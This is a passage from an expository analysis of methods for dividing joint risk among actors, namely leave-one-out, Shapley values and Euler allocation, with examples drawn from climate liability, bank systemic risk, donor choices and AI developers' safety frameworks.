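Researchers have applied leave-one-out attribution most thoroughly to climate change. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimated the global economic losses from extreme heat caused by individual fossil fuel companies' emissions. They simulated the global temperature with all emissions, then without the carbon dioxide and methane from one company's operations and products. They used the difference to calculate how much hotter the five hottest days of each year had become in each region, and how much income people had lost as a result. The emissions linked to Chevron caused an estimated $1.98 trillion in losses between 1991 and 2020, with a 90% range from $791 billion to $3.6 trillion.

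In this case, the separate contributions of the five largest emitters sum to $9.4 trillion, close to their joint contribution of about $9 trillion. The figures are close because global losses rise almost in a straight line with emissions, by $834 billion for each percentage point of all emissions since 1850. A company's estimated contribution therefore depends little on whether its emissions are counted first or added to everyone else's.

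Callahan and Mankin held the global oil trade constant, so their result assumes that no rival would have sold the oil that Chevron did not. If rivals had made up half of the missing emissions, Chevron's contribution would have been roughly half as large. The result also depends on the start date. A company responsible for 5% of emissions caused losses of $4.2 trillion if the count begins in 1850, but $2.5 trillion if it begins in 1990, around the time a scientific consensus on climate change formed.

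### Adding one actor instead of removing one

Add-one-in attribution starts with none of the actors present and measures how much risk one of them brings:

v(i alone) − v(nobody)

In the three-actor example, add-one-in attribution gives the base provider 1 and the other two actors 0, for a sum of 1 out of 10. It leaves out all the complementary risk that leave-one-out attribution counts repeatedly. With substitutable risk, the errors are reversed. Each of the three rival developers would produce a 72% risk alone, so add-one-in attribution gives them an impossible total of 216%.

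One compromise is to average the two methods. Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* for 213 heatwaves and 180 fossil fuel and cement producers. Because the probability of a heatwave does not rise linearly with temperature, removing a producer's emissions from today's climate gives a different answer from adding them to a climate without the other producers' emissions. Quilcaille and colleagues expected the true contribution to lie between the two. The sum of the averages and the contributions of other influences on the climate matched the total probability within its margin of error for every heatwave except one in Cyprus, which they dropped.

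The average does not work so well everywhere.

| Example | Joint risk | Sum, leave-one-out | Sum, add-one-in | Sum of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base provider, fine-tuner, deployer | 10 | 24 | 1 | 12.5 |
| Three rival developers | 89.28% | 8.64% | 216% | 112.32% |
| Two interchangeable models | 6 | 0 | 12 | 6 |

Averaging counts each two-actor term once, so it is always right for two actors. But it counts a three-actor term one and a half times and a ten-actor term five times. It is therefore poorly suited to a supply chain in which the worst outcomes need many companies at once.

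The heatwave study also shows how a low baseline can make a small contribution look very large. According to Quilcaille and colleagues, even the smallest of the 180 producers made 16 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely. That figure is relative to their probability in a preindustrial climate, when some of these heatwaves were almost impossible. If the original chance was one in a billion, adding a chance of one in 100,000 multiplies it by about 10,000. An AI company that multiplied a negligible risk by 10,000 might likewise have added very little to the joint risk.

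### Rescaling the contributions to fit

Any set of positive contributions can be made to add up by multiplying them all by the same number. In the three-actor example that number is 10/24:

| Actor | Leave-one-out contribution | Rescaled share |
|---|---|---|
| Base provider | 10 | 4.17 |
| Fine-tuner | 8 | 3.33 |
| Deployer | 6 | 2.50 |
| Total | 24 | 10 |

Tasche (2007), in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*, discusses measuring each business unit of a bank by the difference between the capital the bank would need with and without that unit. These contributions usually add up to less than the capital the whole bank needs, because losses in one unit often coincide with gains in another. Some banks use the same repair and scale the contributions up to match the total.

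Tasche objects that the rescaled figures can mislead a bank about which units to expand. He proposes a test based on the ratio of expected profit to risk. If a unit's ratio, calculated from its assigned risk, is higher than the whole bank's, then expanding that unit slightly should raise the bank's ratio. Rescaled contributions do not generally pass this test, and neither do the original ones, because it concerns small changes in size, for which Euler allocation is the suitable method. But the original contributions do give the effect on the bank's risk of closing a unit altogether, and rescaling loses that information.

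Rescaling can change a regulator's decision, as the deployer in the AI example shows. Suppose a regulator values the benefits of the deployer's service as highly as avoiding a risk of 4 in 10,000 per year. The risk would fall by 6 in 10,000 if the deployer stopped, so by that valuation the service should close. A regulator who used the rescaled share of 2.5 in 10,000 instead would keep it open.

Rescaling is also unstable when the contributions are close to zero. Suppose model A alone would produce a risk of 5.7, model B alone 5.9, and both together 6. The models are almost equally dangerous, but A's leave-one-out contribution is 0.1 and B's is 0.3. Rescaling these to sum to 6 gives A a share of 1.5 and B a share of 4.5. B's share is three times A's because of a difference of 0.2, which is far smaller than the error in any real estimate. If either model alone produced the full risk of 6,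 both contributions would be zero and rescaling would be impossible.

### How AI companies use marginal risk

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks for advanced AI by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors. The baselines differ:

| Company and date of text | What the company compares its model with |
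|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The risks that other AI systems pose; for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A high-risk system that another developer has released without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models of similar ability with weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | A world without this particular model |
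| Microsoft, February 2025 | Existing tools and information, including models with downloadable weights |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Published research and existing tools, such as internet search |

Meta's version is the closest to the formula. A model reaches the company's critical threshold only if a specified catastrophe would not happen without that model. Two equally capable models could therefore both stay below the threshold, because the catastrophe could happen with either one alone, as with Parfit's two shooters.

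OpenAI and Google DeepMind apply the comparison to safeguards rather than to withdrawal. They ask how much the risk would rise if they protected their own models less strictly, given what other developers have already released. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows this only if the company confirms that the risk landscape has changed, announces the adjustment, judges that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach.

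Anthropic has changed its position most. It originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. By May 2025, its policy allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor had crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer commits the company to reducing the absolute risk of its models to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors do.

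The July policy does require more disclosure. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must report how its models and protections compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight trust must both approve the report. The company also commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is limited. Reporting both figures is a sensible precaution, because in the three-developer example a reader who saw only the 2.88 would not know about the 89.28.

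Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe. That developer's leave-one-out contribution would then be negative. This is possible, but it depends on the numbers. Suppose the third developer in the example had a 50% chance of aligning its system while the other two still had 10%. The total risk would be 76.1% with the third developer and 86.4% without it, a contribution of −10.3 points. The contribution is negative only if the third developer's chance of success is above about 19%. Between 10% and 19%, it increases the total risk even though it is more careful than its rivals.

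Measuring marginal risk against a competitor is difficult even without such forecasts, because a company must judge both the abilities of the competitor's model and the strength of protections it cannot fully see. Williams and colleagues note that in May 2025 Anthropic could not yet say whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for stricter protections, and applied them as a precaution. They also argue that weaker safeguards would leave the risk of deliberate misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the competitor's riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. For accidents, such as harmful medical advice, the risk would also grow with the number of people using a poorly protected model.

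Leave-one-out attribution also depends on the order in which companies act. Suppose three developers have equally capable models, and the risk is 1 while all of them keep strong safeguards but 6 as soon as any one drops them. The first to drop them adds 5, and the second and third add nothing. Once all three have weak safeguards, the first developer's contribution is also 0, because restoring its safeguards alone would no longer lower the risk. The date of a marginal risk estimate therefore matters as much as its baseline.

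### What changes if this one actor stops

Leave-one-out attribution is the right method for deciding whether one actor should stop while the others continue. If a regulator suspended the deployer in the three-actor example, the risk would fall by 6, whatever share of the total another method assigns to the deployer.

The reduction from stopping one actor has to be recalculated each time another actor stops. Once the deployer has stopped, the remaining risk is 4, and stopping the fine-tuner as well would remove 3 rather than the original 8. Stopping the base provider would then remove the last 1. In that order the reductions are 6, 3 and 1, which add up to 10. If the base provider stopped first, that would remove all 10, and stopping the other two would not reduce the risk further.

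## Shapley values: averaging an actor's contribution over every order

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging an actor's contribution over every possible order, so that the result doesn't depend on the actor's place in any one of them. This average is the actor's Shapley value.

### The three-actor example in six orders

The calculation starts with nobody active and adds the actors one at a time. If the base provider comes first, the risk rises from 0 to 1. The fine-tuner then raises it to 4 and the deployer to 10, so the contributions in this order are 1, 3 and 6. This is one of six possible orders.

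| Order of joining | Base provider | Fine-tuner | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base provider, fine-tuner, deployer | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Base provider, deployer, fine-tuner | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Fine-tuner, base provider, deployer | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Fine-tuner, deployer, base provider | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Deployer, base provider, fine-tuner | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Deployer, fine-tuner, base provider | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 4.67 | 3.17 | 2.17 |

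Every row adds up to 10, so the exact averages do too. The leave-one-out contributions gave the same ranking of the three companies but added up to 24.

An actor's contribution depends on who is already present, not on how they got there. The general formula therefore adds up over groups instead of orders. For n actors, with s as the number of members in group S, the Shapley value of actor i is

the sum, over every group S without i, of [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

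The exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to the given number, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, the number of orders for three actors. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The fine-tuner arrives first in a third of the orders, second after the base provider in a sixth, second after the deployer in a sixth, and last in a third. Weighting its contribution in each case by these fractions gives a share of 0/3 + 3/6 + 0/6 + 8/3 = 3.17.

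The first and last terms of this sum are the add-one-in and leave-one-out contributions. Scaringi and Bianchetti (2025) point out in *Sharpening Shapley Allocation* that these two terms have the largest weights whatever the number of actors. With three actors, each has a weight of one third, and the remaining third goes to the groups in between. A simple average of add-one-in and leave-one-out ignores those groups, which is why it gave a total of 12.5 instead of 10.

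Interaction terms give the same answer more quickly. A term appears when its last member joins. In a random order, each member is equally likely to be last, so on average each is credited with an equal share of the term.

| Interaction term | Amount | Base provider | Fine-tuner | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base provider alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Base provider and fine-tuner | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
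| Base provider and deployer | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | 5 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Shapley value | 10 | 4.67 | 3.17 | 2.17 |

The same calculation applies to substitutable risk. In the example of three rival developers, the first to join brings a risk of 72%, the second adds 14.4 percentage points and the third adds 2.88. Across all the possible orders, each developer joins first, second and third equally often, so each has a Shapley value of (72 + 14.4 + 2.88) / 3 = 29.76 points. The three values add up to the total risk of 89.28%, whereas the leave-one-out contributions add up to 8.64 points.

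The developers have equal shares only because they are identical. Suppose an attack needs a hacking tool and any one of three interchangeable models. Adding the tool makes the attack possible unless the tool joins first, so its share of the risk is three quarters. Adding a model makes the attack possible only if the model joins second, directly after the tool, which happens in one twelfth of the orders. Each model's share is therefore 8.3%, and it would fall if a fourth model became available.

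### Shapley's axioms and Young's alternative

Averaging over orders may look like an arbitrary compromise. The case for it rests on a theorem: only one method satisfies a short list of conditions, or axioms. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, uses four, which in the language of risk are:

- Full allocation: the shares add up to the joint risk.
- Symmetry: two actors that add the same amounts to every group have the same share.
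- Null player: an actor that adds nothing to any group has a share of zero.
- Additivity: an actor's share of two risks added together is the sum of its shares of each.

As given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, Shapley's own list has three axioms because it combines the null-player condition and full allocation in one.

The proof treats each term in the interaction table as a separate risk. One term is the 3 that requires both the base provider and the fine-tuner. The deployer adds nothing to it, so by the null-player axiom the deployer's share is 0. The other two actors are interchangeable, so by symmetry their shares are equal, and by full allocation those shares must sum to 3, which gives each actor 1.5. The same argument fixes the division of every other term, and by additivity each actor's total is the sum of its shares across the terms, so the axioms allow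 only one allocation.

Neyman shows that the axioms give a unique result even when applied only to the risk being divided, its versions with fewer actors, and the sums and differences of these. This partly answers the objection that additivity concerns all possible risks, while an analyst usually has only one to divide.

Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, derives the same method without additivity or the null-player axiom. Young keeps full allocation and symmetry and adds strong monotonicity, which requires that an actor's share not fall if its contribution to every group rises or stays the same. An actor's share can therefore depend only on its own contributions.

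This condition matters for incentives, and rescaled leave-one-out contributions violate it. Suppose the base provider eliminates the risk of 1 that its model poses alone, so that the joint risk falls from 10 to 9. The other two companies still add the same amount of risk to every group. The base provider's Shapley value falls by exactly 1, from 4.67 to 3.67, and the other values do not change. Under rescaling, the base provider's share falls by only 0.65, from 4.17 to 3.52. The rest of the reduction goes to the fine-tuner and the deployer, even though neither changed anything.

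### Where the axioms are doubtful for risk

The example of a levy meant to change behaviour showed that full allocation is optional. Whether the other axioms are doubtful depends on what the shares are supposed to express and how the analyst measures risk.

Additivity is natural for expected losses. If cyberattacks cost an expected $100 million a year and epidemics another $100 million, the two together cost $200 million, and it makes sense to add a company's shares of each. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst years, does not always add up this way. Suppose two independent kinds of accident each have a 0.1% chance per year of costing $100 billion. In the worst 0.1% of years, the average loss from either kind alone is $100 billion. The average loss from both kinds together is also about $100 billion, because the worst years almost always contain just one accident. A regulator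 that divided the two risks separately and added the shares would charge the companies for about twice the joint risk. The Shapley value still satisfies the axiom, but the sum of the separate risks no longer equals the joint risk, so the regulator has to divide the joint risk directly. *Explaining Risks* (2025) similarly warns that methods for attributing a financial model's average prediction do not necessarily carry over to measures of risk.

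The null-player axiom is reasonable for causal contribution but not for blame, because it gives a share of zero to a company that recklessly publishes a dangerous model if, by luck, the model adds nothing to any group.

Symmetry is the most contestable axiom. It determines how to split the 9 in 10,000 risk that comes from combinations of companies, using no evidence about the companies except the risk levels. A fine-tuner therefore gets the same share whether it knew what the deployer was planning or had no means of knowing.

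### Banks and systemic risk

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, brought Shapley values to financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. American authorities had rescued the insurer AIG because they feared its failure would harm the wider economy, whereas the Bank of England had let the bank Barings fail in 1995 because it expected little effect on other banks. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009), in *The systemic importance of financial institutions*, proposed to measure such differences in importance by dividing the risk of the whole financial system among its institutions.

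Their risk function gives the expected shortfall of every possible group of banks over the worst 0.2% of outcomes. A bank fails when the value of its assets falls too low. That value depends on one shock that hits all banks and another that hits only that bank. When a bank fails, its creditors lose 55% of what it owed them. The researchers simulated many such shocks for imaginary banking systems. In one set of simulations, three big banks made up 40% of the system and a varying number of small banks made up the rest. Every bank had a 0.1% chance of failing.

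| Small banks | Size of a big bank relative to a small one | Shapley share of a big bank relative to a small one | Share of the three big banks | Expected shortfall, cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 42.8% | 9.8 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 56.8% | 9.4 |
| 15 | 3.3 | 8.4 | 62.6% | 9.3 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 12.9 | 66.0% | 9.25 |
| 25 | 5.6 | 17.8 | 68.1% | 9.23 |

A bank's share of the risk rises faster than its size. In the last row, a big bank is between five and six times as large as a small one but bears about 18 times as much of the risk. The big banks are the same in every row, but their share grows because the rest of the system is divided into smaller banks, which seldom fail in large enough numbers to cause an extreme loss.

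*Allocating Systemic Risk to Individual Institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2009) proves a general version of this result, and *Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value* (Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio, 2016) is the finished study. The proof compares two banks that differ only in size. If the smaller bank and certain others failing together is bad enough to count as an extreme event, then so is the larger bank failing with those same others, but the reverse need not hold. The larger bank therefore appears in more of the extreme events and loses more in each.

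The result depends on measuring risk by expected shortfall, so it does not follow that the largest AI company must bear a more than proportional share of the risk. Dividing expected losses instead would have made each bank's share exactly proportional to its size. The theorem also assumes that a bank adds the same or less risk to a group as the group grows. The rival developers resemble this case, since each adds less than the one before. In the supply chain the opposite happens, since the fine-tuner adds nothing alone, 3 when it joins the base provider, and 8 when it joins the other two together.

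Similarity between banks also raised their shares. In a system of 20 equal banks, Tarashev and colleagues increased the exposure of ten banks to the common shock and left the other ten unchanged. The first group's share of the risk grew from 44% to 60%. The shares of AI developers whose models have the same flaw would rise in a similar way. Using market data from the end of 2007 for 20 large international institutions, the researchers found that size, chance of failure and exposure to the common shock were not good substitutes, each on its own, for the full calculation. The institution with the fourth-largest share was one of the smallest and least exposed, but it was comparatively likely to fail.

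Different risk functions can also give the same total but different shares. In another example, five banks each make up 7% of the system and five each make up 13%. Tarashev and colleagues measured the system's risk as the loss it has only a 0.1% chance of exceeding. This was 14.3 cents per dollar, the loss if two large banks fail. If a group's risk is its expected loss in that event, the large banks bear 100% of the risk. When the banks' fortunes became more closely linked, the total rose to 15.4 cents, the loss if four small banks fail, and the small banks then bore 100%. If a group's risk is instead the loss that the group itself has a 0.1% chance of exceeding, the large banks bear 66% in the first case and 72% in the second. The researchers recommend this second risk function for measuring contributions, and the first for setting fair premiums on insurance against the event.

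Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis also tested what a regulator could do with the shares. When banks differed only in their exposure to the common shock, capital rules that equalised their shares reached a target level of risk with less total capital than rules that made every bank equally safe. In their 2010 slides, *Allocating systemic risk across institutions*, they add that the opposite can happen when more factors interact. The model leaves out loans between banks, through which one failure can cause another; Drehmann and Tarashev later added these.

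### Too many groups to assess

Each additional actor doubles the number of groups, so ten actors can form 1,024 groups and 20 can form more than a million. Scaringi and Bianchetti, who work on risk at banks, timed the full calculation for one common risk measure on a laptop processor. With 1,000 simulated outcomes, it took 1.4 seconds for ten trading units and 47 minutes for 20. They estimated that it would take almost six days for 27.

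Analysts usually draw some orders at random and average over those. The contributions in every single order add up to the joint risk, so the estimated shares do too, however few orders the analyst draws. The error in each share shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many. Scaringi and Bianchetti also run each order backwards, so that an actor that came early in one order comes late in the next. They found that sampling starts to take less computation than the exact calculation at somewhere between 10 and 14 units.

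Sampling largely solves this problem for banks, because a computer can calculate the risk of any group from the same records of gains and losses. AI catastrophes have no such records, so someone has to judge how dangerous each group would be. An expert who took only one minute per group would need 17 hours to judge all the groups that ten companies can form. Sampling helps less here, because even 20 random orders of ten companies would require judging well over a hundred different groups.

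Estimating interaction terms directly may be more practical. If experts are confident that no dangerous combination involves more than two of the ten companies, they need to assess only 10 single companies and 45 pairs. But if they are wrong, the estimate could miss much of the risk. In the three-actor example, leaving out the term for all three actors together would omit half of it.

### Orders that could not happen

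In four of the six orders, the fine-tuner or the deployer joins before there is a model to fine-tune or deploy. An analyst could exclude these orders, or weight the possible ones by how likely they are.

| Orders counted | Base provider | Fine-tuner | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six, equally | 4.67 | 3.17 | 2.17 |
| Base provider first, then either | 1 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Base provider first, fine-tuner second in 80% of cases | 1 | 4 | 5 |
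| Only base provider, fine-tuner, deployer | 1 | 3 | 6 |

*Using Shapley's asymmetric power index to measure banks' contributions to systemic risk* (Garratt, Webber and Willison, 2012) applies weighted orders to bank failures. It defines a systemic crisis as the point at which the failed banks together hold more than a set fraction of all bank assets. The bank whose failure crosses that threshold scores 1 and the others score 0. Each kind of shock to asset prices makes the banks fail in a particular order, with the most exposed and least well-capitalised first. A bank's share is its average score over all the shocks. If two banks hold the same mix of assets, the better-capitalised one can never fail before the other, so orders in which it does get no weight.

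In that study, the order is part of how the harm comes about, whereas the ordinary Shapley formula uses orders to average over groups. "The fine-tuner without the base provider" is a meaningful group with a risk of 0, even though no company ever fine-tuned a model that didn't exist. Few regulators would also want to count only the historical order, because the base provider would then bear just the 1 in 10,000 risk that its model poses alone, however easy it was to foresee what others would do with it. The companies that came later would bear all the complementary risk.

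The historical order does give the right figure for one purpose, a deployer's decision whether to deploy once the fine-tuned model exists. It assigns the deployer 6, its leave-one-out contribution.

### Companies that split or merge

A company can change its Shapley share by splitting, as data suppliers do when they register under several names. If a catastrophe requires three companies and one of them splits into two firms that are both necessary, their combined share is a half instead of a third.

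The game theorist Guillermo Owen devised a version for actors that belong together, which counts only the orders in which the members of a group arrive consecutively. If the two new firms are treated as a group, together they again bear a third, or a sixth each. In the three-actor example, grouping the fine-tuner with the deployer leaves four orders. Averaging over these gives the base provider 5.5, the fine-tuner 2.75 and the deployer 1.75. The pair's total of 4.5 is what one merged company would bear.

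Banks face this problem because their trading desks belong to divisions. Scaringi and Bianchetti note that a division's share, calculated as one unit, generally differs from the sum of its desks' shares, and they describe three ways to reconcile the two. A bank can scale the desks' shares to fit the division's, which would give the fine-tuner and the deployer 2.67 and 1.83, close to Owen's result. It can also ignore the division-level calculation and add up the desks' shares, which here gives 5.33. Or it can divide the division's share using only the interactions inside the division. This method would fail in the AI example because the fine-tuner and the deployer produce no risk without the base provider.

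None of these methods determines which actors should count as a group. Subsidiaries of one parent are an easy case, but an independent fine-tuner and deployer would also like to be grouped, because grouping cuts their joint share from 5.33 to 4.5 and raises the base provider's share. A regulator could test for common ownership or control, as competition authorities do, whether or not grouping lowers the actors' joint share.

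### Equal splits and unequal knowledge

Tarashev and colleagues defend equal splitting as fair because any two actors change each other's shares by the same amount. The deployer's presence raises the fine-tuner's share from 1.5 to 3.17, and the fine-tuner's presence raises the deployer's from 0.5 to 2.17, an increase of 1.67 in both cases. This property is attractive when neither party has a better claim than the other, but less persuasive if only the deployer knew that customers were using the system to attack networks, or if only the base provider could have built in a safeguard.

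A weighted Shapley value splits each interaction term in proportion to weights instead of equally. If the base provider has twice the weight of each other company, perhaps because it has the most control, it bears 2 of the 3 it produces with the fine-tuner and half of the 5 that needs all three. The shares become 6.17, 2.25 and 1.58. The method gives up symmetry but keeps full allocation. Its weakness is that the risk function doesn't determine the weights, so the companies would argue about those instead.

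The baseline that replaces each company with a careful version of itself may be a better way to account for fault. A company that already took all reasonable care would add nothing to any group, so its share would be 0 under the null-player axiom. The standard of care would take into account what each company knew and could control, which courts and regulators are used to discussing in that context. However, the shares would add up only to the part of the joint risk that more care would have avoided.

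### The debate among effective altruists

People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good, usually judge a donation by its leave-one-out contribution, which they call its counterfactual impact. Sempere (2019) argued in *Shapley values*, a post on the movement's forum, that this is often a mistake.

In one example, two donors, Alice and Bob, have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project that needs both donations and produces 15 units of benefit, or each can fund a separate project that produces 10. By the leave-one-out measure, each donor contributes 15 to the shared project and 10 to a separate one, so both choose the shared project and the total benefit is 15 instead of 20. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for the shared project and 10 for a separate one, so donors using Shapley values would choose the separate projects.

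In another example, Sempere imagines ten people who each replicate and publish GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI at first held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. They cause 10 million units of damage, but any one of them would have caused all of it alone. Each person therefore has a leave-one-out contribution of zero but a Shapley value of 1 million. Sempere considers the leave-one-out measure a failure here because under it nobody is responsible for the damage.

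The main reply on the forum was Parfit's argument against equal shares. Suppose Bob has already paid for the shared project, and Alice can either complete it and create 15 units or create 10 elsewhere. If she credits herself with only half of the 15, she will compare 7.5 with 10 and make the worse choice. Defenders of Shapley values answered that Bob's payment is no longer a decision, so the calculation should treat it as fixed and credit Alice with the full 15. That is correct, but with only one actor left, the Shapley value equals the leave-one-out contribution.

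The two sides then disagreed about how often other people's decisions are fixed. One defender pointed out that large funders watch each other and adjust their budgets from year to year, so a payment that looks settled today is part of a longer negotiation. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for situations that involve cooperation.

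A different reply shows that when donors can duplicate each other's work, maximising each donor's Shapley value per dollar does not necessarily maximise the total benefit per dollar, contrary to Sempere's claim. Suppose one charity can save three lives with $5,000 and has no use for more, and another can save one life with $5,000. If two donors each give $5,000 to the first charity, each has a Shapley value of 1.5 lives. Either would score only 1 by switching to the second charity, so neither has a reason to switch, and three lives are saved instead of four. Leave-one-out contributions correctly favour switching, since a donor contributes 0 by staying and 1 by switching.

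Rival AI developers can also duplicate each other's work, and for them the Shapley value and the leave-one-out contribution can even have opposite signs. In the earlier example, the third developer had a 50% chance of aligning its system while the other two each had 10%, and its presence lowered the total risk by 10.3 points. Its Shapley value is still positive, at 8.3 points compared with 33.9 for each of the others, because it joins first in a third of the orders and would produce a 40% risk alone. Its leave-one-out contribution is negative when its chance of success exceeds about 19%, but its Shapley value is negative only above about 65%. Stopping this developer because its Shapley value is positive would remove the safest of the three and raise the total risk.

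A developer with an 80% chance of success would have a Shapley value of about −7.8 points. Negative shares are awkward for a levy, and Scaringi and Bianchetti suggest two fixes for banks. The first sets negative shares to zero and scales the others down to fit the total. The second drops the minus sign before scaling, which would charge this developer 6.3 points even though it reduces risk. Only the first would be defensible for AI companies.

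## Euler allocation: dividing risk as banks divide capital

A bank keeps some of its own money in safe assets to absorb unexpected losses. Regulators set a minimum for this reserve, called risk capital, and raised it after the 2008 financial crisis. In a 2014 trial of new rules for trading risks, 44 banks reported that their requirement would rise by 54% on average (Li and Xing, 2019, *Capital Allocation Under the Fundamental Review of Trading Book*). Capital is costly to hold, so a bank wants to know how much of it each trading desk uses and whether the desk earns enough to justify it.

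A bank usually needs less capital than its desks would need separately, because the desks seldom all lose money at once. Scaringi and Bianchetti point out that the capital a desk would need on its own therefore doesn't show how much of the bank's capital it uses. Euler allocation is one standard way to divide the smaller total.

### The formula and Euler's theorem

Let u be the scale of an actor's activity, such as the amount of money a desk invests, and let R be the total risk. The actor's Euler share is

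u × ∂R/∂u

The second factor is a partial derivative, the rate at which total risk rises when this actor grows slightly and the others stay the same.

The shares add up to the total risk R if R is homogeneous of degree one, which means that multiplying every actor's activity by any positive factor multiplies the risk by the same factor. If every actor grows by a very small percentage, say 0.01%, the total risk also rises by 0.01%. Each actor's growth adds 0.01% of its own Euler share, and these additions make up the whole rise, so the shares must sum to R. More generally, Euler proved that if R is homogeneous of degree k, meaning that multiplying all activity by t multiplies the risk by t^k, the terms add up to k × R.

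A bank has two desks whose results are independent. It measures risk by the standard deviation of its yearly profit, which describes how widely profits spread around their average. Desk A has a standard deviation of $3 million and desk B one of $4 million. Because the results are independent, the squares of the standard deviations add, so the bank's risk is √(9 + 16) = $5 million. If a and b are the desks' sizes relative to their present sizes, the bank's risk in millions of dollars is R = √(9a² + 16b²), and its derivatives with respect to a and b at a = b = 1 are 9/5 and 16/5.

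| Method | Desk A | Desk B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone risk | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Euler share | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Leave-one-out contribution | 1 | 2 | 3 |

### Which desk to expand

The main argument for Euler shares is that a bank can use them to decide which activities to expand. A desk whose expected profit is high relative to its assigned risk should be worth expanding, but rescaled leave-one-out contributions can pick out the wrong desk. Suppose desk A expects a profit of $1 million and desk B $1.9 million, and the bank's total risk is $5 million. The bank's ratio of profit to risk is 2.9/5 = 0.58. Rescaling the leave-one-out contributions to sum to $5 million gives desk A a risk of $1.67 million and a ratio of 0.60, so the bank would expand it. Desk A's Euler share is $1.8 million, which gives a ratio of 0.56. This is below the bank's ratio and counts against expanding the desk.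 If desk A grows by 10%, the bank's profit rises to $3 million and its risk to $5.19 million, so its ratio falls slightly to 0.578.

Tasche shows that if risk changes smoothly with the sizes of the desks, only Euler shares correctly signal whether a desk is worth expanding, whatever profits the desks expect. If a desk's assigned risk differed from its Euler share, some combination of profits would make the desk look worth expanding when it wasn't, or the reverse, as happened with desk A. By Euler's theorem, shares can both give the correct signal and add up to the total risk only if the risk measure is homogeneous of degree one. Other researchers reached the same formula in other ways. Denault, for example, derived it from game theory.

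In the table, each desk's leave-one-out contribution is smaller than its Euler share. Tasche states that the contribution never exceeds the share when the risk measure is smooth, homogeneous of degree one and sub-additive, meaning that a combination is never riskier than the sum of its parts. Under these conditions, the rate at which a desk adds risk never falls as the desk grows. For desk A, the rate climbs from 0 when the desk is tiny to 1.8 at its present size, with an average of 1. The leave-one-out contribution multiplies the desk's size by the average rate, while Euler allocation multiplies it by the final rate. Under the same conditions, no desk's Euler share exceeds its stand-alone risk.

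The AI supply chain example does not meet Tasche's conditions. The base provider alone produces a risk of 1 and the fine-tuner alone 0, but together they produce 4, so the risk is not sub-additive. The leave-one-out contributions add up to 24, although the joint risk is 10. Under those conditions, their sum could not exceed the joint risk.

Banks also use Euler shares to find dangerous concentrations of risk. Tasche divides each desk's share by its stand-alone risk, which gives 60% for desk A and 80% for desk B, compared with 5/7 = 71% for the bank as a whole. Growing desk A slightly would therefore spread the bank's risk more widely. A ratio near 100% for the whole bank means its desks tend to lose money together. AI developers whose systems share a flaw would also have a ratio near 100%, because their systems would tend to fail together.

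### Shares of the worst losses

For expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst outcomes, the derivative has a simple meaning. An actor's Euler share is its own average loss in those outcomes. Suppose the worst 1% of outcomes for three AI developers consists of two equally likely cases, with losses in billions of dollars:

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
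| First case | 100 | 0 | 20 | 120 |
| Second case | 0 | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Average (Euler share) | 50 | 40 | 30 | 120 |

If developer A grew by 1%, its loss in the first case would rise from 100 to 101, and the expected shortfall would rise by 0.5, which is 1% of A's share of 50. This holds as long as the growth doesn't change which outcomes are among the worst 1%.

Removing a developer can change which cases are among the worst 1%. Suppose there is a third case, as likely as each of the other two, in which only developer B causes a loss, of 60. With all the developers included, this loss is too small to be among the worst 1%. Without developer A, the total in the first case drops to 20, so the third case replaces it. The expected shortfall falls from 120 to 90, the average of 120 and 60, so developer A's leave-one-out contribution is only 30. The three leave-one-out contributions are 30,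 40 and 30, which add up to 100 instead of 120.

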